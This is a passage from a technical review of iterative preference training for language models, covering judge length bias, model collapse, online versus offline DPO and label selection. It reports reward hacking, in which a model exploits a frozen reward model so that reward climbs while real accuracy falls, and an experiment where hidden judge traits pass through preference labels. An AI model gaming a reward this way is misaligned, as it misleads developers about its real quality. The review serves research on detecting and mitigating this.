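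The same bias would have done little harm in round one, when answers A and B were a full point apart and B would have needed more than 100 extra words to overtake A. The bias hasn't changed, but the quality gap is now small enough for the bias to decide the label. PLE's preset threshold has the same problem, since it gives full strength to ever smaller gaps.

Rerunning the judge doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing groups of answers is more robust to noisy labels than comparing single answers. Averaging over a group reduces random errors, but not a preference for longer answers that affects every comparison. Consistency checks between two versions of a model also miss any bias that both versions share.

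A held-out judge, one not used in training, can reveal the problem if its errors differ from the training judge's. A judge without the length bias would show the fall from 3.0 to 2.6. But a held-out judge that adds 0.008 per word would score C at 3.32 and E at 3.40, wrongly confirming the apparent improvement. In this example, a judge ranks the two answers correctly only if its bias is below about 0.0067 per word.

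Checking outputs against known answers avoids this difficulty. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems with a frozen reward model. Around step 120, the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 to below 52 per cent. The reward alone would have suggested a large improvement. The final MATH500 score they report is 29.7 per cent, compared with 54.6 before training.

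Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found a similar divergence in clinical counselling and creative writing, where no program can check an answer. When they trained on a reward model alone, the reward model's scores kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that earned higher scores spread to most answers, and even to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score.

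### Length over repeated rounds

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of splitting the same amount of training data into more rounds. In each round, Mistral 7B wrote new answers and PairRM chose the best and worst. Using more rounds with fewer pairs in each gave higher peak performance and more stable training, which they attribute to more recent answers and a more recent reference model. However, iterative training also made answers much longer, and Shen and colleagues warn that excessive length can lower performance and stop further rounds from helping.

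Shen and colleagues found that the two answers in a self-generated pair are hard to tell apart. The UltraFeedback pairs, written by several models, averaged 0.64 on a measure of sentence similarity, while pairs written by Mistral alone averaged 0.86. The average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers differed by about 100 in UltraFeedback but by less than 3 in Mistral's pairs. The researchers suspect that such pairs are hard for a reward model to rank, and that forcing the language model to separate the two answers makes its own answers long and less informative.

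Their remedy uses the reference model as a second opinion. Write $s_\theta$ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $s_{\text{ref}}$ for the same difference under the reference model. DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_\theta-s_{\text{ref}}))$. Their version is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta-(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{ref}}\,]\big)$$

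with $\alpha$ above zero. If the reference model also favours the chosen answer, the push towards it becomes stronger, and otherwise it becomes weaker. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so this also discourages length. Suppose the chosen answer is longer and has a log-probability of −130, against −110 for the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the initial push falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the shorter answer had won instead, the push would have risen to 0.73.

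The full method, AIPO, adds a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. On Mistral 7B, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 29.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 26.4 per cent for an earlier iterative DPO model that used the same judge. Its answers averaged 2,423 characters and the earlier model's averaged 2,736, so AIPO reduced the length problem but did not eliminate it.

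Length can also distort an estimate that uses no reward model. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to cite the sentences in a document that support each statement in its answer. The model's own likelihoods supply the reward:

$$R(E)=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E)$$

Here $r$ is the statement, $C$ is the whole document and $E$ is the set of cited sentences. If a citation is good, the cited sentences alone make the statement likely, and removing them from the document makes it unlikely. If the statement's log-probability is −10 given only the cited sentences and −30 given only the rest of the document, the reward is 20.

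The formula has a loophole. A model that cites the whole document keeps all the support in the first term and leaves none in the second, which earns a high reward for a useless citation. Chuang and colleagues therefore limited the length of citations. They also added random nearby sentences to the rejected citations when these were shorter than the chosen ones, so that the model couldn't learn simply to cite more. GPT-4o, which had no part in the reward, then judged the citations. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents:

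| Training | F1 | Citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| 2,000 examples, balanced lengths | 71.5 | 105.7 |
| 2,000 examples, unbalanced lengths | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| 8,000 examples, balanced lengths | 64.4 | 195.2 |

Training made the citations worse without balancing. Training on 2,000 examples with balancing improved them, but a single round on 8,000 lost nearly all of that gain. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the model drifted too far from the data because they used the SimPO loss, which has no reference model to limit the drift.

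Training then ran for three rounds, each with 2,000 new examples based on the latest model's answers. The citations improved in every round, but most in the first. The later gains may be smaller because fewer mistakes remain or because the reward is worse at separating the remaining candidates, and we can't tell which from the three scores.

### Labels that carry a judge's traits

A judge's bias usually shows in the answers it prefers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge can also pass on a trait that is unrelated to those answers. Their experiment, which used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, had five steps:

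1. One copy, the student, continues short lists of numbers, writing five completions for each list.
2. The other copy, the judge, has instructions to love a particular animal, such as cats. The researchers calculate each completion's log-probability under these instructions and subtract its log-probability under neutral ones.
3. The completion with the largest difference becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest becomes the rejected answer.
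4. The student trains on 10,000 chosen completions by imitation, or on 30,000 pairs with DPO. Another copy of the student trains with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.
5. Both students answer 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal.

The numbers never mention animals, and a student without the preference wrote them. If the labels carried only information about the quality of the completions, the two students should like the animal equally. The table shows how many points higher the first student's preference was than the swapped student's, after one round and after a second round with new completions:

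| Animal | Imitation, round 1 | Imitation, round 2 | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The trait passed through the labels, most strongly with DPO for cats and lions. According to the paper's abstract, the effect strengthens over rounds, but this holds only for imitation. With DPO, the effect weakened for all three animals.

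Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as a single bit of information, but their judge picks the best and worst of five completions, which allows 20 outcomes, or about 4.3 bits per prompt. This is still very little, but the choice of which completions form the pair also carries information.

A judge that stated its preference in text was much less effective. When the trait came only from the judge's instructions, the student trained on its labels showed a stronger preference than the swapped student on 0 per cent of the questions for cats, 12 per cent for lions and 34 per cent for pandas, so the effect was in the wrong direction. When the judge had already acquired the preference through training and was also given the instructions, the figures rose to 84 per cent for lions and 62 per cent for pandas, but only 2 per cent for cats.

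The result is most relevant to self-labelling, because the score in step 2 has the same form as the implied reward that Spread Preference Annotation uses to label pairs. A model that labels its pairs this way might reinforce traits unrelated to the task, and inspecting the answers wouldn't reveal this. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be on ordinary answers, where real differences in quality also influence the labels.

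### Adding generated data or replacing the old data

Training repeatedly on generated data can damage a model even without a biased judge. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and later output became narrow and faulty, a decline called model collapse.

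Sampling alone can start the loss of rare content. If a model mentions starch in 1 per cent of its answers about stale bread, a sample of 100 answers has a 37 per cent chance of never mentioning it. A model trained only on that sample would have no examples of the starch explanation to learn from.

Whether the old data stays in the dataset makes a large difference. Suppose a model has to learn one number, such as the average length of a good answer. It first learns from $n$ real examples, which vary around the true value with variance $\sigma^2$. In each later round it generates $n$ examples, which vary around its current estimate by the same amount, and learns the average again. If the new examples replace the old ones, each round adds a full new error. If the new examples join the old ones, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so its error counts for only $1/k$. The variance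 of the estimate after $k$ rounds, counting the first, is

$$\text{replacing: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,k\qquad\qquad \text{adding: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

The sum in the second expression never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds follow. After ten rounds, the variance is 10 times its original value if new data replaces the old, but 1.55 times if new data is added to the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same contrast for linear regression. They also observed it in language models and image generators, where replacing the data led to collapse and accumulating it did not.

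Accumulating data limits random error, but it only slows the drift caused by a biased judge, and that drift has no upper limit. Suppose the judge's selection shifts every generated batch by the same amount $b$. After ten rounds, the estimate is off by $9b$ if the data is replaced each round and by $b(1/2+1/3+\dots+1/10)$, or about $1.9b$, if it accumulates. After a hundred rounds, the errors are $99b$ and about $4.2b$.

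Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier could also prevent collapse by choosing which generated examples to keep. They tested this on calculating matrix eigenvalues and summarising news. In alignment, the judge acts as the verifier, so its errors matter more than whether a model wrote the data.

In alignment, keeping old answers protects variety, but they may also be the outdated targets that revision is meant to remove. The simple example doesn't have this problem because its true value stays the same. Iterative label refinement is a compromise that replaces only a small share of the demonstrations each round, though even that did harm without a judge.

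### Updating the judge along with the model

If the judge fails because the answers have changed, an obvious response is to keep training it as well. Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, does this for mathematics by combining a reward model, which handles varied formats, with Math-Verify, whose acceptances are nearly always right. Each training step has five parts:

1. The language model writes 16 answers to a problem.
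2. The reward model scores each answer with the correct result in view, and GRPO trains the language model on the scores.
3. Math-Verify looks for correct answers among the 16, and Cooper picks one of those it accepts at random.
4. An assistant model rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result. Math-Verify checks the new version, and the assistant tries again if the program still accepts it.
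5. The reward model trains to score the correct answer above the altered one, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The check in step 4 is weaker than the one in step 3. In Hong and colleagues' own test, 204 of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct, so a rejection is weak evidence that an altered answer is wrong. The method mostly depends on the assistant following its instructions.

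The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

Hong and colleagues report an average score of 38.9 for Qwen trained with the frozen reward model, but the five scores they list average 29.2. By either figure, training with the frozen reward model made Qwen much worse, and training with the updated reward model made it better. Cooper's average reward stayed near 0.5 instead of climbing to 1.0.

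The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed within half a percentage point of 89.7 per cent throughout the updates. The frozen version had scored about the same, yet the language model learned to exploit it. A reward model can therefore be accurate on other models' answers and still be exploited by a model trained against it. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives similar evidence. It trained reward models on deliberately misleading examples before using them for RLHF, and didn't update them later. The most heavily trained one had a higher error on ordinary held-out data than the original, but a separate language model judge preferred the answers of models trained with it.

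Cooper beats Math-Verify alone by only about half a point. The known answers provide most of the benefit, and a developer who has them could use them directly. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to extend to tasks without clear criteria for correctness.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) updates the judge, a reward model, without known answers or new human labels. The reward model first ranks the language model's answers, and DPO trains the language model on the best and worst. The reward model then trains on pairs that treat the updated language model's answer as better than the earlier version's, mixed with pairs labelled by the original reward model. Finally, the language model trains again with the updated reward model.

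Training the reward model to prefer the new answers is circular, because they count as better only because the language model was trained to score well under the old reward model. If the old reward model favours length, the language model moves from C to E, and the reward model then learns to prefer E to C. Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the old reward model clearly prefers the earlier answer, and they stop if the new answers win less than 60 per cent of comparisons. Neither check catches this error, because both rely on the old reward model, which prefers E.

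Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 nevertheless rose from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent, compared with 47.2 for iterative DPO with a fixed reward model. Its answers were also longer, at 2,177 characters against 1,930. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the judge's average accuracy rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent. The net gain came entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 9.3 points. A different model, Mistral 7B, reached a win rate of 46.8 per cent when trained with the updated judge, compared with 42.0 with the original.

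This probably worked because the new answers were better on average, so the labels were right more often than wrong. Geng and colleagues' weak pairs worked for the same reason. But the labels stay mostly right only while the language model is still improving. Once the model starts to exploit the judge, training on the labels makes the judge favor the answers that exploit it. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimization may occur if the rounds continue without limit.

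Later work updates the reward model more often. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains it at every step on groups of the language model's latest answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) also updates the two models in turn, using new preferences from a simulated judge. This worked better than updating the language model without a reward model. The paper reports that earlier online methods collapse after some number of batches, so new feedback alone evidently isn't enough to keep training stable. It reports preventing the collapse with a small change to the language model's update rule.

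Baldo and colleagues instead add a second judge to look for the reward model's mistakes. In their method, Dynalize, a language model periodically reads answers from the current training run and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. With Dynalize, training could continue for longer and gave better results on outside benchmarks than with the reward model alone. Dynalize still helped after they retrained the reward model on the habits it had found, which suggests that correcting known weaknesses doesn't stop the model being trained from exploiting others.

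## Whether revised targets beat a fixed dataset on equal terms

Even with a reliable judge, revising targets may not be worthwhile. Methods that update their data usually use more generated text, more judgments and more computing time than the fixed-dataset methods they are compared with, and any of these could explain a better score.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and plans three passes over them. A fixed dataset needs 20,000 answers and 10,000 preference labels, and the model trains on each pair three times. If the model instead generates a new pair for each prompt on every pass, training uses 60,000 answers and 30,000 labels, so this method has the advantage of more data. Limiting both methods to 10,000 labels removes that advantage but gives the fixed dataset another, because it still gets three passes while the new pairs cover only one. A fair test therefore keeps as much as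 possible equal, including the prompts, number of labels, judge, generated tokens and training compute, and varies only the answers or only the labels.

New answers can't literally keep old labels, because a label belongs to a pair. The nearest equivalent is a judge that stays frozen while the answers change. This gives four combinations:

| | Original labels, or a frozen judge | Revised labels, or a judge that changes |
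|---|---|---|
| Old answers | Offline DPO | POWER-DL, PLC-DPO |
| New answers | Online DPO with a frozen reward model | Mutual-Taught, Spread Preference Annotation |

Most experiments compare the two cells in the first column. In the top row, comparing POWER with POWER-DL isolates the effect of the revised labels, which added 2 to 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. In the bottom row, Mutual-Taught scored about 7 points higher than iterative DPO with a fixed reward model. None of these experiments fills all four cells with the same model, prompts and judge. PLE does not fit in the table because it changed the answers, the prompts and the loss together.

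### Old answers against new ones

In 2024 researchers were still asking whether alignment needs newly generated answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training on four public datasets of summaries, chat, and helpful and harmless dialogue. It used IPO, a relative of DPO that trains the preference margin towards a fixed value. The online version's judge learned from the same preference pairs that the offline version trained on, so online training had no extra human information.

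At the same divergence from the starting model, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. But Tang and colleagues equalised only divergence and deliberately left compute out of the comparison. They also tested several explanations for the gap. Neither the range nor the quality of the answers in the dataset explained it alone, and larger models didn't close it. Offline training improved, though, when the answers in the dataset resembled those of the starting model.

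Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the generator, the copy of the model that writes the answers used for training. The generator receives the current model's parameters after every $s$ training steps. Training is fully online when $s=1$ and offline when the generator is never updated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where Math-Verify checked the answers, and separately on 1,000 user requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. For the WildChat requests, a frozen reward model, Athene-RM-8B, picked the best and worst answers.

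The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-corrected win rates with a version of GPT-4 as judge, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard:

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, renewed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, renewed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
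| DPO, renewed every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's gain on MATH500 and AlpacaEval 2. Revised labels can't explain the difference, because neither judge changed during training. Training on another model's answers can't explain it either, because the offline answers came from the starting model, the kind of static data that had worked best for Tang and colleagues.

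It is less clear whether the online runs also had more data. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the randomness of answers generated during offline training, which suggests that the old generator kept writing new answers throughout. If so, the online and offline runs had about the same number of answers and verdicts, and the comparison is fair. If the offline runs reused a single batch, the chat comparison is unfair, because the offline model would have seen each pair up to about 47 times. One pass over the 1,000 requests took 32 steps, and training lasted up to 1,500.

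Online training also had drawbacks that these four columns don't show. Answers to the chat requests grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher, and the MATH500 score of the model trained online on chat alone fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on both kinds of task together avoided that drop.

### How often to renew the answers

In mathematics, renewing the answers every 100 steps worked as well as renewing them at every step. The differences on MATH500 were only slightly larger than the standard errors of about 1.2 points. For chat, renewing the answers every 5 or 10 steps gave most of the benefit. The ten-step version scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, but it came within 2 points on every other combination of chat benchmark and judge. Waiting 100 steps made chat training unstable. With only 1,000 requests, the model went through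 the full set three times before the answers changed.

The loss also affects how much delay a model tolerates. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. They sampled answers every 64 steps instead of every step, taking 64 times as many each time to keep the total the same. Ordinary GRPO performed significantly worse with this delay, but GRPO with a modified loss reached 59.3 per cent accuracy on MATH500, the same as fully online GRPO.

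*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the test to delays of up to 128 steps on Qwen3 1.7B. At the longest delay, GRPO did better on all five benchmarks with importance weights in the loss, which correct for the difference between the model that wrote an answer and the model now learning from it. The paper's own method beat both versions of GRPO on all five.

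Long tasks may need more frequent renewal, because one outdated step affects everything after it. *RTPO* (2026) trains a model to search, starting with the last step of each task and working backwards. It judges each earlier step by how the rest of the task goes, which requires a model to write the remaining steps. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, Qwen3 8B scored 29.13 per cent when the current model wrote those steps and 23.30 per cent when the initial model had written them. Those percentages would fit 30 and 24 correct answers out of 103, so the difference may be only six questions.

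### Matching online training with fixed data

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a better loss could make new answers unnecessary. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using answers from other models in the offline runs and answers from the current model in the online runs. The same reward model ranked both sets of answers, and both kinds of run used the same number of training examples. Online training reached 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

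They then made two changes to the loss and left the offline dataset alone:

1. Every few steps, replace the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier.
2. For each token, divide its probability under the current model by its probability under the reference model, and limit this ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss. A token outside the range adds nothing to the gradient.

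With a moving reference and limits on the ratio, offline training matched online training for DPO, GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. The moving reference accounted for most of the improvement but wasn't enough on its own.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that online sampling resembles people's perception of what a model is likely to write, and that limiting the ratios imitates the same distortion. They assume, without testing it, that a pattern measured with bets on money also applies to text.

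Part of what looks like harm from old answers may be an effect of the old reference model. In DPO, the push from a pair shrinks as its margin grows. With a fixed reference, the push falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2. Replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model brings the margin back to nearly zero and the push back to about 0.5.

In at least some of their runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they updated the generator, because answers to mathematics problems otherwise tended to become very short. An offline run on that schedule never updates either model, so part of the gap between offline and online DPO could come from the newer reference. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Tang and colleagues found one even when both methods kept the original reference.

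The modified loss doesn't make every dataset work well. Liu and colleagues divided the offline answers into four groups by their average log-probability per token under the starting model, and the least likely group gave significantly worse results. That group's averages ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, or a typical token probability of 36 to 70 per cent. Fixed answers seem to work best when the starting model could plausibly have written them.

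A weak judge can even make fixed data the better choice. Afzali trained Qwen 2.5 3B with confidence-weighted DPO on either a fixed dataset or the model's own new answers, with the same weak judge labeling both. The fixed dataset gave consistently better results. The judge had learned from answers like those in the dataset, and the stronger model's new answers were unlike them.

### Both kinds of data in Apertus 1.5

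*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between offline and online DPO in the complete training pipeline for Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models from a collaboration led by Swiss public institutions. The models have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then preference training. For preference training, the smaller model uses online DPO and the larger uses offline DPO followed by online DPO.

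For the static dataset, 24 models of 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered every prompt. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored the answers, and each pair consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt. The answers in the 245,898 pairs differ by an average of 3.8 points on a scale from one to five. The Qwen3 model also wrote 21.6 per cent of the chosen answers, so its scores may be biased towards its own answers. For online DPO, the current version of the model being trained wrote 12 answers to each prompt, or 8 for the larger model, and a 27-billion-parameter judge scored them only for helpfulness.

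The table shows average scores after each stage. The developers used the development benchmarks to guide their choices and never consulted the held-out ones:

| Stage | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.3 | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| Preference training | 54.8 | 52.6 | 61.2 | 56.4 |
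| Charter alignment | 55.0 | 51.7 | – | – |

The last stage trains the 8B model to follow a published statement of principles. Preference training added 5.5 and 5.9 points on the development benchmarks but only 2.4 and 0.7 on the held-out ones. The developers may have tuned the recipe too closely to the development benchmarks, but the six held-out benchmarks don't include chat or tool use, where preference training helped a great deal.

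In an earlier test, Xu and colleagues applied different kinds of DPO to the same 8B checkpoint:

| Training | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO, then online DPO | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Online DPO with offline pairs mixed in | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Both combinations also trained on more pairs than either method alone. On the final 8B checkpoints, online DPO did as well as the mixture, so the developers dropped the offline data.

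Online DPO's lead over offline DPO is much smaller here than in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues. The comparison is also less controlled, because the two methods used different judges and different versions of the loss. Online DPO's advantage is clearer in following precise instructions than in the average score. In another comparison, online DPO raised the 8B model's score from 80.2 to 86.1 on IFEval, which checks whether responses meet requirements such as a word limit, while offline DPO left the score nearly unchanged at 80.0.

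Because of a programming mistake, the initial model generated all the answers in one set of supposedly online runs, instead of the current model. The best of these runs still beat offline DPO, 56.1 to 55.4. This 0.7-point lead is about the same as the 0.6-point lead in the table above, where the current model generated the answers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training a model on its own answers, even old ones, though the evidence is weak because the checkpoints and benchmarks differ.

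### Why the larger model needed the static dataset

Online DPO alone made the 70B model's answers short and brittle. Reinforcement learning had already cut their average length from 367 to 253 tokens. Online DPO can only choose among answers that the model writes, so if all eight answers are too short, the chosen one is too. The static dataset contained longer answers from other models.

A test from the 70B model's reinforcement-learning checkpoint shows what each kind of data contributed:

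| | Before | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 |
| Average length in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 |
| Degenerate outputs | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% |

Offline DPO restored longer answers and greatly improved chat, but it made the model worse at following instructions and didn't reduce the share of degenerate outputs. After online DPO was added, the final model had 3.3 per cent degenerate outputs and an IFEval score within a point of its score before preference training. The published averages for the final model don't separate the effects of the two stages.

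Online DPO without an offline stage may have failed partly because of poor settings. The test used the 8B model's learning rate, which had already cut the older Apertus 1.0 70B's average answer from 280 to 160 tokens and its coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a stronger divergence penalty avoided most of that damage. The final 70B recipe halved the rate, but Xu and colleagues don't report a run at that rate without the offline stage. The case for the static dataset at this size is therefore plausible but not settled.

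### The price of revision

In these comparisons, more of the gain comes from new answers than from revised labels. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiment, generating new answers under a frozen judge added 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, about eight times the most that dynamic labels added to POWER. The models and data differ, so this comparison is only rough. AIPO's result is consistent with it, since splitting the same amount of data into more rounds raised peak performance.

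Extra compute is harder to rule out as an explanation, because none of these studies gave training on a static dataset the same total compute. Liu and colleagues report that online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as offline GRPO. A developer could spend that time on a larger static dataset, better labels or a wider search for good settings. Training with their modified loss took about twice as long as offline GRPO and matched the online result, so the additional generation wasn't necessary, at least in that experiment.

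Generating and scoring answers takes most of the compute. Revising labels on old answers takes little by comparison, since POWER-DL and PLC-DPO use probabilities that training already calculates. One pass of online DPO on the 8B Apertus model required about 2.9 million answers and used 24 computing nodes for just under 12 hours, with 8 of the nodes running the judge. The 70B model needed 144 nodes for a similar time, even with fewer answers per prompt.

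The static dataset also took a lot of work to build. It began with 6.2 million answers, each scored on four qualities, or about 25 million judgments. But a developer can reuse it. Xu and colleagues tried 60 combinations of settings in one search for offline DPO. A full online pass for each would have required about 175 million new answers.

Using a smaller judge reduces the hardware needed. The original Qwen3 judge needed four nodes, but its 27-billion-parameter replacement fitted on one and did at least as well on three tests of judging. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses another compromise, in which the model writes one batch of answers before training and the developer mixes the resulting pairs with existing data. Training then never has to wait for a judge. The accidental Apertus experiment gives some reason to expect such a batch to provide part of the benefit.

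Renewed data is also harder to reproduce. Recreating an online run requires the same judge, sampling settings and software, and small differences early on can change every later answer. The run in which the wrong model wrote the answers still raised the average by 4.4 points, so a good score doesn't confirm that the data was as fresh as intended.

### Choosing which new pairs to label

Generating answers is often cheaper than having people judge them, so a developer might label only the most useful pairs of answers. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3 8B. The model wrote eight answers to each of up to 20,000 prompts, giving 28 pairs per prompt. The study used DPO's implied reward to estimate the margin within each pair before labelling. PairRM then judged one selected pair per prompt, in place of human annotators.

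Choosing the pair with the smallest margin worked better than choosing at random, which worked better than choosing the pair with the largest margin. The same order held when Yang and colleagues selected prompts instead of answers. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered performance. Over several rounds, training on small-margin pairs kept improving the model, while training on random pairs brought little or no further gain. Using more of the labelling budget in the early rounds worked better than saving it for later.

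This is compatible with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the later comparison in which the model learned most from pairs with a wide quality gap, because the two margins measure different things. Yang and colleagues looked for pairs on which the model had no clear preference, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* used pairs whose answers clearly differed in quality. A pair can meet both conditions. In the bread example, the model might rate answers C and D about equally, although C correctly recommends freezing bread and D wrongly recommends the fridge. Labeling that pair would correct the model's mistake, whereas it already has the right preference between A and B, so a label there would mostly confirm it.

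Selecting small margins is riskier with an unreliable judge. The model ranked only about 55 per cent of the small-margin pairs in the same order as PairRM, compared with 61 to 63 per cent of the large-margin ones. Yang and colleagues treated PairRM's rankings as correct by definition. With human annotators, some small-margin pairs would contain equally good answers, and the developer would be spending the budget on labels little better than chance.
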